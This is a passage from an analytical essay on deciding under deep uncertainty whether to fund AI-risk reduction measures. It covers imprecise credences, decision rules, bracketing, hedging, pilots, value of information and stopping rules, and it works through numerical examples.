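One way to represent complex cluelessness is with imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. The set contains every probability that the evidence supports at least as well as any other. Suppose the evidence about the $10 billion programme supports every π from 0.3 to 0.55 equally well, and r is 1.

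| Backfire probability (π) | Net factor | Break-even probability | Expected net benefit at p = 5% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5% | +10 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 10% | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | −10 |
| 0.55 | −0.1 | none | −15 |

If the baseline risk is below 2.5 percent, the programme loses money at every value of π in the range, so the imprecision makes no difference. Above 2.5 percent, the programme is worthwhile at some values of π but not at others, even if catastrophe is certain. If the range stopped at 0.45, the programme would be worthwhile at every value once the baseline risk exceeded 10 percent. The upper end of the range therefore matters more than its width. The case for the programme is clear if π is certain to be below 0.4 at a baseline risk of 5 percent, or below 0.475 at 20 percent.

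There is reason to doubt that averaging over the range of π is neutral, because the result depends on which quantity we spread belief evenly over, as in the problem of the coloured book. Spreading belief evenly over the values of π gives an average of 0.425 and a threshold of 6.7 percent. Spreading it evenly over the odds of harm to help, which run from 0.43 to 1.22, is just as reasonable, and gives an average π of 0.443 and a threshold of 8.8 percent. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 8 percent would fund the programme on the first calculation and reject it on the second.

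### Why "no verdict" differs from "break even"

At a baseline risk of 5 percent and a π of 0.4, the programme exactly breaks even, so any small improvement, such as cutting its cost by one dollar, would make it worth funding.

If π could be anything from 0.3 to 0.55, the expected net benefit is between −$15 billion and +$10 billion. Cutting the programme's cost by $1 billion moves this range to between −$14 billion and +$11 billion, so the cheaper version is clearly better than the original. But it is still unclear whether either version is better or worse than doing nothing. The same would be true even if the programme were free, because the range would then be −$5 billion to +$20 billion.

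Greaves illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the fabled donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options. Most people in the donkey's position would comfortably pick either one. People who face complex cluelessness often feel uneasy, because they don't know that the options are equally good. An analyst should therefore report the range and state that it doesn't show whether the programme is worthwhile. If the analyst wrote that the programme "roughly breaks even", officials might treat a minor side benefit, such as a few hundred new jobs, as enough to justify it.

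### What the decision rules permit

Maximising expected value requires a single set of numbers, so people with imprecise credences need another rule. The table shows what five such rules permit in a choice between the $10 billion programme and doing nothing, with a baseline risk of 5 percent and π between 0.3 and 0.55.

| Rule | When an option is permissible | Permissible here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No single alternative is better on every probability in the set | Both |
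| Liberal rule | It is best on at least one probability | Both |
| Restrictive rule | No alternative is better on any probability | Neither |
| Supervaluational rule | It is best on every probability; if it is best on only some, there is no fact of the matter | Indeterminate |
| Γ-maxmin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as any alternative's | Doing nothing |

These names follow Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) where it differs from Greaves, who uses "liberal" for the rule that Mogensen calls maximality. In Mogensen's terms, the liberal rule and maximality can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose experts are split between two models. On one model, programme A gains $10 billion and programme B loses $15 billion. On the other, A loses $15 billion and B gains $10 billion. The liberal rule forbids doing nothing because it is not the best option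 on either model, but maximality permits it because neither programme beats it on both.

Mogensen tentatively favours maximality because it doesn't rank one option above another when the first is better on some of your probabilities and worse on others. But the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out an awkward consequence. Suppose someone offers you two bets in a row on the same event. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does, and the second reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Yet if your probabilities for the event run from below 40 percent to above 60 percent, maximality lets you turn down each bet and give up the certain $5.

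Γ-maxmin avoids this result if the person plans ahead, but it requires people to act as though the worst estimate for each option were correct. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The rule can even require someone to pay to avoid free information. Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising explanation of why cluelessness feels uncomfortable, because we want to do what is permissible and, under that rule, there is no fact about what that is. But the rule gives an official who has to sign or refuse a grant no more guidance than maximality does.

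Elga concluded that there is no plausible rule for acting on imprecise credences. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, looks for a solution in the philosophy of mind. Building on work by Moss, Lennertz proposes that people who have to act must "identify with" one precise credence. A funding body could similarly adopt a π of 0.42 as a working figure and use it consistently. That would stop it from turning down both bets in pairs like Elga's, but it would not show that 0.42 was the right figure.

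### Mogensen's argument from imprecision

Mogensen uses maximality to challenge some of the most confident claims about effective giving. He compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation could, on a 2018 estimate, do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. He argues in four steps that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity:

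1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible effects over the very long run.
2. Our evidence about those effects is so incomplete and ambiguous that a reasonable person may have imprecise credences about them.
3. The set of probabilities is wide enough that at least one of them favours Make-A-Wish.
4. Maximality is plausible enough that we can't rule it out, and it permits any option that no single alternative beats on every probability.

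The first step depends on how much could be at stake. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If malaria nets change that risk even slightly, by affecting economic growth or the pace of technology, the change matters more than the lives the nets save directly.

The third step is the weakest. Mogensen admits he cannot prove it, because there is no accepted theory of how wide the set should be, and he relies on an intuition he expects most readers to share. He is sceptical that work on AI risk would do better than malaria nets, because nobody can observe its long-run effects, but he says the question needs more study. He is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, though he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating our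 uncertainty.

A break-even calculation for an AI measure doesn't need the first step, because a catastrophe that kills billions of living people is costly enough by itself. The third step then becomes a claim about a particular measure, which an analyst can check, and the result can differ between measures. The hypothetical pause by some developers had a relative harm (r) of 2 and a 60 percent chance of backfiring if a rival was close behind. If the chance of a close rival could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, the overall probability of backfire (π) ranges from 0.18 to 0.42. At a baseline risk of 20 percent, the pause is worth its cost only if π is below 0.32, so the calculation can't settle whether to support it. The technical safety programme, with an r of 0.5, is much less sensitive to imprecision. Even at a baseline risk of 5 percent, it is worth its cost unless π could be above 0.53,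 and the estimate was 0.15.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, defends a more sweeping conclusion. The argument begins with unawareness. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone. Others we can describe only coarsely, as when "misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge variety of futures, some much worse than others. It has three premises:

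- **Normative.** To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect that our idealised self would rank either act higher, or rank them equally. We should then give up both precise expected values and best guesses about which act is better.
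- **Empirical.** Our understanding of any two acts is in fact that coarse, at least partly because of unawareness.

Impartial concern for everyone's good therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer any act to another. People can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

Applied to AI risk, the argument implies that any precise net estimate is arbitrary, because the evidence gives no reason to choose one number over many others. Two analysts might agree on every known route to harm and still set π at 0.42 and 0.52 because they guess differently about what everyone has overlooked. With r at 1, the threshold is 6.25 percent for the first analyst, while for the second no threshold exists. DiGiovanni modelled an AI safety intervention and found that it did good on some reasonable estimates and harm on others, with no principled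 way to weigh those estimates against each other.

How much this matters depends on the size of the allowance for unknown effects. The earlier calculation assumed that these effects were equally likely to be good or bad. If their chance of being harmful could instead be anything from 20 to 80 percent, and the known routes give a π of 0.2, then a 10 percent allowance puts π between 0.2 and 0.26 and the threshold between 1.7 and 2.1 percent. A 50 percent allowance puts π between 0.2 and 0.5, and the threshold rises from 1.7 percent until, at a π of 0.5, no threshold exists.

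DiGiovanni thinks that unknown effects dominate when the goal is to improve the world as a whole. We have little understanding of how superintelligent AI or a civilisation spread through space would behave, and people who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project. These are good reasons for doubt about the next million years, but they apply less strongly to the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade, which depends more on companies and governments we can observe.

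### Do the unknown effects cancel?

The philosopher William MacAskill gives what he calls the standard Bayesian response. An act may do great harm through effects nobody could foresee, but it may equally do great good, so we can rely on the effects we can estimate. This treats unknown effects as simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is different from knowing that they balance. For example, if we discover a new way for a measure to backfire, that should change our view of what else we have missed, and we can no longer assume that the unknown effects balance.

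A commenter on DiGiovanni's post saw this reply as good news, because if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct for the bias and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions, so the overall correction is unclear. For a particular measure, whether we can tell which way to correct is partly an empirical question. If people had searched only for its benefits, we would at least know the direction of the correction.

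In a 2021 paper on the importance of the far future, Greaves and MacAskill accept that credences might be imprecise, but they don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. That is one life for every $100,000, or 100,000 lives for the $10 billion programme.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) calls this an unjustified amount of confidence, because attempts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

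The disagreement depends on whether a reasonable person could think the net factor is zero or less. If the future might contain trillions of people, even a net factor of 0.02 could save far more than one life per $100,000, but a net factor of −0.02 would lose lives on the same scale. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need to rule out harm on average, and the large number of future lives doesn't help them do so. Karnofsky's near-even odds make harm hard to rule out for AI safety work as a whole, though it is easier to rule out for a well-understood project with few ways to cause harm.

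### The case for precise credences

Greaves herself says the right response to complex cluelessness may be to settle on one set of probabilities and maximise expected value, which Mogensen calls the "Naive Response". In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) defends precise estimates on practical grounds and argues that people like us make better decisions when we commit to a number. Lewis also notes that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and thinks a similar process should give us better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are best.

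DiGiovanni objects that "better decisions" needs a standard. If it means doing better on average across many decisions, someone has to say how much each kind of decision counts, which brings back the precise probabilities in dispute. *The learning trap*, a 2026 essay, tries to move past this disagreement by simulating agents with precise and imprecise credences, but whoever writes the simulation also chooses the worlds the agents face.

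The forecasting record supports using precise probabilities in an AI calculation for conditions that someone can later check, such as whether a rival catches up. DiGiovanni argues that we have no such evidence for judgments of total value.

Another common argument is that refusing to compare two options is useless because we have to choose one anyway. DiGiovanni agrees that we must choose but denies that this gives us a reason for either option. An official can fund the $10 billion programme because the law requires it or voters want it, without claiming that the calculation favoured it.

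### Whether the argument proves too much

Halstead, commenting on Pablo Stafforini's 2019 forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, objected that similar reasoning would leave us unable to make ordinary choices. We can't foresee all the ways crossing a road will affect our own lives, yet it would be foolish to step out without looking. Smoking might conceivably help someone find a partner, but it is still a bad idea.

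Another commenter, Max Daniel, replied that we know much more about our own future than about the good of the world. A person's life is short, so side effects have less time to build up, and people can notice and correct mistakes. For example, a person can quit a job they were wrong to take ten years ago, but can do little about having saved a drowning child who grew up to be a dictator.

DiGiovanni gave a similar answer to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who pointed out that we lack precise models and overlook possibilities even in fairly simple decisions. DiGiovanni says a problem is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. An analyst can apply that test to an AI intervention by varying the arbitrary assumptions and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

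Greaves is less sure that everyday cases are different. Choosing a career, having a child or going to war also involves good reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Most people accept that such choices are partly arbitrary and make them anyway. She suggests that either donors who feel paralysed are overreacting, or imprecise credences do not explain what is troubling them.

### The 2026 forum debate

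In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited objections to DiGiovanni's argument. The accompanying competition drew 76 essays, according to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, one of DiGiovanni's co-authors. They saw some promise in the winning essays but said their minds had not changed significantly, and they did not award the largest prize, of up to $50,000. All three had already defended the importance of cluelessness in their own work, so their verdict is weak evidence of how strong the essays were.

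Several entries criticised maximality. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who thinks the probability that an AI pause lowers existential risk is between 45 and 65 percent. If r is 1 and the pause is free, maximality does not settle whether to pause, even though three-quarters of that range favours the pause.

Vinding (2026) argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities. The values at the ends of a range are the hardest to justify including, so they should not block a conclusion that the other values support. For example, with the $10 billion programme at a baseline risk of 20 percent, moving the end of the range from 0.47 to 0.48 changes the result from a clear case for the programme to no verdict.

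DiGiovanni rejects attempts to combine the set into one estimate, because the weights would be as arbitrary as a precise probability. This is a fair objection to a formula presented as giving the right weights, but it is less convincing when nearly every reasonable weighting gives the same answer. If only values of π between 0.54 and 0.55 counted against a measure, an analyst could report this and let officials decide whether to ignore those values.

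### Setting aside the unclear effects

People who reject DiGiovanni's conclusion still have to say which premise is wrong, because the practical advice depends on which one they reject. Those who think we should form best guesses have to include in them every strange consideration they can think of. Those who reject the normative premise may instead ignore the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest, which Kollin and colleagues call bracketing.

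Mogensen's two charities, with numbers invented for illustration, show how bracketing works. The malaria charity does 10 units of good for one child, and Make-A-Wish does 1 unit for another. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30 percent with the Make-A-Wish donation, but could be anything from 30 to 80 percent with the malaria donation. Make-A-Wish then has a total expected value of 6, while the malaria charity's is between −60 and 15. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future generations, which leaves 10 units against 1 and favours the malaria charity.

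The simplest version leaves out each person for whom the comparison is unclear, but this can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose policy A gives 1 unit of good to Ann and 10 units to either Bob or Carl, depending on an event whose probability nobody can estimate. Policy B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever man gets nothing under A. However the event turns out, B does 20 units of good in total and A does 11. But it is unclear which policy is better for Bob or for Carl, so the simplest version counts only the effect on Ann and recommends A.

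Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three together, so B is the better option under this version.

Even this version can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because it ignores different people in each comparison. Someone who followed such a ranking might make a series of trades and end up with a worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by comparing whole plans instead of single steps, but the corrected rule sometimes chooses an option that bracketing would rank lower in a direct comparison. They also suspect that it may fail to recommend gathering useful information. DiGiovanni raises the more basic problem that there seems to be no principled way to group the effects.

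Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. A commenter on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that this need not exclude AI risk, since many people who worry about AI think it could soon kill the same people that malaria nets protect.

Under bracketing, whether the $10 billion programme is worth funding depends on which effects are unclear. If π for a near-term catastrophe could be anything from 0.3 to 0.55, bracketing sets aside the effect on the risk and leaves only the cost to today's taxpayers, so the programme is not worth funding at any baseline risk. If π is between 0.1 and 0.3 and only the effects on the far future are unclear, bracketing sets those aside, and the programme is worth funding at any baseline risk above 2.5 percent.

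### Catastrophe risk and total value

A measure can clearly lower the risk of catastrophe and still have an unclear effect on the total value of the future. For example, survivors of a dangerous period might spread factory farming to other planets. DiGiovanni distinguishes not knowing whether an intervention makes an outcome less likely from not knowing how good that outcome is compared with the others.

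Suppose the far future, if humanity survives, could be worth anything from −$10,000 trillion to +$10,000 trillion. The table gives the programme's expected net benefit in billions of dollars at a baseline risk of 5 percent, first counting only the original $1,000 trillion loss and then adding the value of the far future.

| Backfire probability (π) | Original loss only | With the far future |
|---|---|---|
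| 0.1 to 0.3 | +10 to +30 | −370 to +430 |
| 0.3 to 0.55 | −15 to +10 | −190 to +210 |

In the top row, the programme is clearly worth its cost as protection against a catastrophe, but its total value is undetermined. More research on how AI safety measures backfire could narrow the range for π but would not settle whether the far future will be good.

In 2023, Daniel still thought that preventing human extinction was good in expectation, but warned that a particular attempt to prevent it could make it more likely. Someone with that view can judge a measure unless its effect on the risk of extinction is unclear.

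A government agency can usually stop at the middle column, because its job is to protect people who are alive now or soon will be, and a catastrophe would be terrible for them whatever happens in a million years. A donor who wants to do the most good over all time needs to give a reason for leaving out the far future.

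## Choosing a portfolio, a pilot or a delay

A funder who can't tell whether a measure will help or harm can divide the money among several measures, test the measure on a small scale, or wait for better evidence, rather than fully fund or reject it. These options are often worthwhile, but they don't make a harmful measure beneficial.

### Spreading money and hedging

Splitting money among several measures makes extreme results less likely, but the expected result is still the average of the parts. Suppose each of 100 independent measures has a 40 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. A funder who puts everything into one measure has a 40 percent chance of doing good, but a funder who divides the money equally among all 100 has only about a 2 percent chance, because the combined result will almost certainly be close to the average, which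 is negative.

Spreading money across projects helps a funder when their average effect is positive. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky, Rob Wiblin doubted that doubling all work on AI safety would have only a 51 percent chance of making things better. Karnofsky replied that near-even odds apply to a person choosing a project, and that the odds improve with more projects because their errors partly average out. With 10,000 independent projects of equal size, each with a 51 percent chance of helping, there is about a 98 percent chance that more of them help than harm. But if every pair of projects has a correlation of 0.1, that chance stays near 53 percent however many projects there are. AI safety projects are probably correlated, since competition between developers could make many of them fail at once.

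A hedge combines measures that fail in different circumstances. In the next table, measure A does well in one of two states of the world, and measure B does well in the other. The last two columns give the expected value, first if state 1 has a 60 percent chance and then if its chance could be anything from 30 to 70 percent.

| | State 1 | State 2 | 60% chance of state 1 | 30% to 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
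| All to A | +10 | −8 | 2.8 | −2.6 to 4.6 |
| All to B | −6 | +9 | 0 | −1.5 to 4.5 |
| Even split | +2 | +0.5 | 1.4 | 0.95 to 1.55 |

Someone who trusts the 60 percent figure should put everything into A, which does twice as much good on average as the split. Someone with imprecise credences, who can say only that the chance lies between 30 and 70 percent, has a reason to split the money, because only the split has a positive expected value across that whole range. The split also suits a funder with difference-making risk aversion, since it does some good in both states.

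The mixture avoids harm in every state only if between 37.5 and 53 percent of the money goes to A. If both measures failed in state 2, no split could prevent harm there.

### When a hedge adds something

*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, a 2020 forum post by Michael St Jules, argues that a portfolio can be better than doing nothing on every plausible view, even when each part might be harmful. St Jules imagines three programmes: one mainly helps poor people, one farmed animals and one wild animals. The table shows each programme's worst plausible effect on each group, per unit of money.

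| Programme | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | +100 | −300 | −50 | −250 |
| Farmed animals | −10 | +100 | −100 | −10 |
| Wild animals | −10 | −10 | +100 | +80 |

Every programme might harm some group. But if a funder spends one unit on the first programme, four on the second and five on the third, the worst-case totals are +10 for people and +50 for each group of animals.

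A commenter on the post pointed out that if it makes sense to add up the effects on different groups, as in the last column, the wild animal programme beats doing nothing even in its worst case. It gains at least 80 for each unit of money, compared with 11 for the portfolio. The commenter showed more generally that when worst cases can all happen together, a portfolio that is sure to do good must contain at least one measure that is sure to do good by itself. The hedge is therefore useful only to someone who cannot compare the groups.

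St Jules replied that worst cases sometimes can't happen together. For example, measure A does worst when state 1 has a 30 percent chance and measure B does worst when it has a 70 percent chance, and those chances can't both be right. An analyst who recorded only the two ranges would put the worst expected value of the split at about −2, when it is actually 0.95. Measures that all aim to prevent the same catastrophe can therefore hedge each other only if their worst cases can't happen together. The analyst should list the states of the world and work out what each measure does in each one, because separate ranges for π don't show whether this condition holds.

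### Centralising or dispersing control of AI

Hedging seems natural when choosing between centralising and dispersing control of AI, because centralising makes a loss of control less likely but a seizure of power by a small group more likely. Karnofsky thinks almost any AI policy pushes towards centralisation or dispersal, and so has close to an even chance of doing harm.

The table's payoffs for the split hold only if A and B don't interfere with each other. Suppose state 1 is the world where loss of control is the main danger, A centralises control of AI, and B disperses it. A government that licensed a single developer and then published that developer's model weights would undo the first measure with the second. If interference lowers the payoff by one unit in each state, the split yields +1 or −0.5, and its expected value is no longer guaranteed to be positive.

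A better hedge would limit both who may build the most powerful systems and what those builders and the government may do with them, for example through outside audits and court review. The limits on use guard against a seizure of power without adding developers. Wiblin suggests looking for policies of roughly this kind, which reduce one danger without increasing the other as much.

For splitting the money to make sense, half the money also has to buy roughly half the effect. Karnofsky's computer security example shows that it may not. Suppose ten companies have equally capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, the public gains little, because a thief can go to the other seven. Making those three models impossible to sabotage would help more, because the world would then have three reliable AI systems instead of none. Partial funding is more useful against sabotage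 than against theft, so a small share of a portfolio spent on theft protection may be wasted.

Unknown effects can also undo a hedge that seems sound. The commenter on the hedging post worried that if every available measure might be harmful overall, no combination of them would resolve our cluelessness. Suppose there is an unforeseen third state in which A loses 8 and B loses 6, so the split loses 7. The split is sure to have a positive expected value only if the third state has less than a 12 percent chance. Unknown states could be good as well as bad, but a funder who chose A and B because their known failures offset each other has no reason to expect their unknown failures to offset each other too. For example, a rushed international crisis might lead to military use of both centralised and dispersed AI.

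### Choosing what is good enough

The even split is not the best choice at any probability, but it does acceptably at all of them. Some analysts think acceptable results across the whole range are the better goal when probabilities are poorly known. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this approach robust satisficing. The decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. A decision-maker who maximises expected value instead picks the option with the highest average outcome, even if a small change in the probabilities would make it a bad choice.

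In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the version that the policy analyst Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, a research organisation. In one application, RAND researchers compared ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions across 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. They looked for the policy that came close to the best available result in most combinations, without trying to say which combination was most likely. They found that a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies can do better than a tax alone under certain conditions.

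The next table applies several rules to A and B, giving equal weight to every chance of state 1 between 30 and 70 percent.

| | Average expected value | Share of the range where it is best | Share where it achieves at least 0.5 | Share where it achieves at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 1.0 | 46% | 57% | 36% |
| All to B | 1.5 | 54% | 67% | 42% |
| Even split | 1.25 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
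| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Expected value favours B. Robust satisficing favours the split if the funder requires at least 0.5, but B if the funder requires at least 2. Its recommendation therefore depends on the threshold, and is only as well justified as the funder's reason for choosing it.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each plausible probability counts as a voter. Under ordinary voting, where each voter names one favourite, similar candidates can split the vote. If B came in two nearly identical versions, each might be best on only 27 percent of the range, and A would win with 46 percent. That would be a poor reason to choose A, since anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. Approval voting avoids this problem, provided that the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend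 on the other options.

For that reason, the two philosophers reject RAND's usual practice of judging each option by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best option available. They add that regret is a strange way to think about catastrophes. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable, no choice would cause any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

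The main objection is that the rule relies on the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. To say an option does well on "most" of the range, someone has to decide how much each part of the range counts. If those weights are probabilities, they imply a single best estimate, which for the table is a 50 percent chance of state 1. The funder might as well then maximise expected value and choose B. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one value in the range were correct, and that the evidence may not single out any value. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because supporters of the method often describe the true probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that true ones exist.

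The case for robust satisficing also rests mostly on intuition, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies that governments chose this way. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion, and allow that some other voting method might be better still. An analyst can use robust satisficing alongside expected value to check a hedge, by reporting how much of the plausible range gives an acceptable result.

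### What it is worth to learn the direction

If the direction of the effect is the problem, the funder can try to learn it before spending the money. Take the $10 billion programme at a baseline risk of 2 percent, with π = 0.3 and r = 1, and assume it is certain to have some effect. If it helps, it is worth $20 billion before costs and $10 billion after them. If it backfires, the total loss is $30 billion. Acting at once therefore loses $2 billion on average:

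0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

Suppose a study could first reveal whether the programme would help or backfire. The funder would go ahead only if it would help, which gives a 70 percent chance of gaining $10 billion, or $7 billion on average. Without the study, the best choice is to do nothing, which is worth zero, so the funder should be willing to pay up to $7 billion for the study. The next table repeats the calculation, in billions of dollars, at other levels of baseline risk.

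| Baseline risk | Act at once | Learn the direction first | Most the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| 10% | 30 | 63 | 33 |

If we could learn for free, and with certainty, whether the programme would backfire, the threshold would fall from 2.5 percent to 1 percent, where it stood before we allowed for backfire. Knowing this would be valuable even when the programme already looks worthwhile. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, acting at once is worthwhile, but avoiding the 30 percent of cases that backfire would be worth another $18 billion.

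A study is worth less if it might get the direction wrong. At a baseline risk of 2 percent, a study that identifies the direction correctly 80 percent of the time is worth $3.8 billion, and one that does so 60 percent of the time is worth $0.6 billion. Below about 56 percent accuracy, a study is worth nothing, because the funder should decline the programme whatever the result. A study that only refines the estimate of π can also be worthless. At this baseline risk, the programme pays for itself only if π is below 0.25, so research that could move the estimate from 0.3 to anywhere between 0.26 and 0.34 would not change the decision.

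The change in risk is far too small to measure, so researchers have to study the conditions that determine its direction, which is often enough. For the pause by some developers, π was 0.6 if a rival was close behind and zero if not, the two cases were equally likely, and r was 2. If the pause had the same cost, efficacy and 2 percent baseline risk as the programme, knowing the direction of its effect would again be worth $7 billion. Knowing only whether a rival is close would be worth $5 billion, and market analysts and intelligence agencies could investigate that.

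Lewis argues that people who want to influence the long-run future have probably neglected this kind of work, answering the decisive questions with rough guesses and then putting great effort into easier questions that matter less. Clatterbuck adds that people who are averse to ambiguity have a further reason to pay for research, since it reduces ambiguity. But if Karnofsky is right that new considerations push the odds of doing good closer to even, a study of a measure's total effects on the far future will seldom settle anything, and the money would be better spent on narrow questions with checkable answers.

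### Pilots and stopping rules

A pilot is a study that carries out part of the programme. Suppose the funder spends $1 billion on the first tenth of the programme, which does a tenth of the good or harm, and then judges with 80 percent accuracy whether the programme does good or harm. At a baseline risk of 2 percent, the pilot loses $0.2 billion on average, but choosing whether to continue is worth $3.4 billion. The plan is therefore worth $3.2 billion, compared with a loss of $2 billion from committing to the full programme at the start.

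Relying on a pilot assumes that a small version behaves like the full one. Rivals might ignore a one-month pause by a single company but rush to exploit a two-year pause by several, so the pilot would look safe when the full measure was not. A pilot can also cause damage itself, as the AI tests that reached real systems in 2026 did. Pilots are most informative when the feared harm, such as firms cutting their own safety work in response to a new rule, would appear early and at a small scale.

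A stopping rule serves the same purpose during the programme. Suppose the $10 billion programme spends equal amounts each year for ten years, and officials are sure to notice a backfire eventually and stop. The table gives the expected net benefit, in billions of dollars, at a baseline risk of 2 percent.

| Officials stop a harmful programme after | Harm builds up evenly | All the harm is irreversible from the start |
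|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 years | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 10 years (never) | −2 | −2 |

If harm builds up evenly, the programme is worthwhile as long as officials stop it within about seven years and nine months if it backfires. If the harm is irreversible from the start, stopping saves only money, and officials must stop the programme within about three years and four months for it to be worthwhile. Irreversible harms include publishing a dangerous technique and letting a rival gain a lead that it can then extend. The funder should check for harms like these before the programme begins.

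A stopping rule should state in advance what officials will look for, when they will look and who can end the programme. Otherwise the people running it will be tempted to explain away bad signs. It also helps if stopping is the default, as with a law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, because then the programme can end without anyone admitting a mistake.

Making a law easier to reverse can also shorten its benefits, though. Clatterbuck reports that in Rethink Priorities' models of the long-run future, an action's value depends heavily on how long its effect on risk lasts. A law that Congress overturns after five years is worth much less than one that lowers the risk for a century. If a law is easy to repeal, a later government could repeal it even though it works, perhaps without looking at the evidence. An expiry date is therefore a good idea only if someone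 will find out whether the law is working before it expires.

### The cost of waiting

Learning takes time, and a programme that starts late may prevent less harm. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, waiting for a perfectly accurate answer is better than acting at once if the delay reduces the programme's effect, whether good or bad, by less than about half. If the answer will be only 80 percent accurate, waiting is better only if the delay reduces the effect by less than about 35 percent.

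How long the funder can wait depends on when the danger will come. If the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, waiting for a two-year study loses about a fifth of the benefit, and the study is well worth doing. If the risk is spread over only the next three years, the same wait loses two-thirds. Acting at once is then the better choice if the baseline risk is 5 percent. If it is 2 percent, the funder should decline, because by the time the study ended even a helpful programme would no longer cover its cost.

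People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have more reason to replace long studies with quick checks. Even on a three-year timescale, a month spent finding out how close the nearest rival is uses little of the available time.

### Options that other people will use

The value of waiting depends on whoever gets the information using it well. That is a reasonable assumption when a funder keeps money in reserve for its own later use, but less reasonable when the plan is to give a government new powers over AI and let it decide later whether to use them. Wiblin suggested preparing policies that would allow governments to either centralise or disperse AI, depending on which danger turned out to be greater. Karnofsky replied that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but here an unknown future government will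 make it.

Suppose a campaign gives the government the authority to run the $10 billion programme, and a future government will learn whether the programme helps or harms. At a baseline risk of 2 percent, the authority is worth $7 billion if a careful government runs the programme only when it helps. The authority loses $2 billion if the government runs the programme regardless of the evidence, and $9 billion if the government runs it only when it does harm, for example to entrench itself. If the future government will be either the careful one or the one that ignores evidence, the authority is worth creating when the careful one has more than a 22 percent chance of being in office. If the alternative is the government that wants to entrench itself, that chance must be more than 56 percent.

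Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, one of the companies such powers would restrain. But in the same interview he says he sees no way to reduce AI risk to a low level without government policy. His doubt is a good reason to specify the option narrowly. An authority to halt one kind of training run, with court review and an expiry date, gives a bad government less to misuse than a general emergency power over AI.

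### Clatterbuck's ranking of AI actions

Knowing in advance which kinds of AI measure are most exposed to backfire would save a lot of work. In the 2024 talk, Clatterbuck tentatively ranked actions by whether they are unlikely to make things worse, likely to make a difference, and predictable. Protective equipment and air filters against pandemics do well on all three. They would prevent ordinary illness even if no catastrophe were coming, and it is hard to see how they could cause one.

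Clatterbuck then sorted three kinds of AI work in the same way, after warning the audience to be very skeptical of this part of the talk. The order is one philosopher's judgment, and no data or model supports it. The table compares it with what has happened or appeared since.

| Action | Clatterbuck's rating | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and evaluations | Fairly safe | Tests of dangerous capabilities reached real systems in 2026; a mathematical model showed that weak rules can reduce safety |
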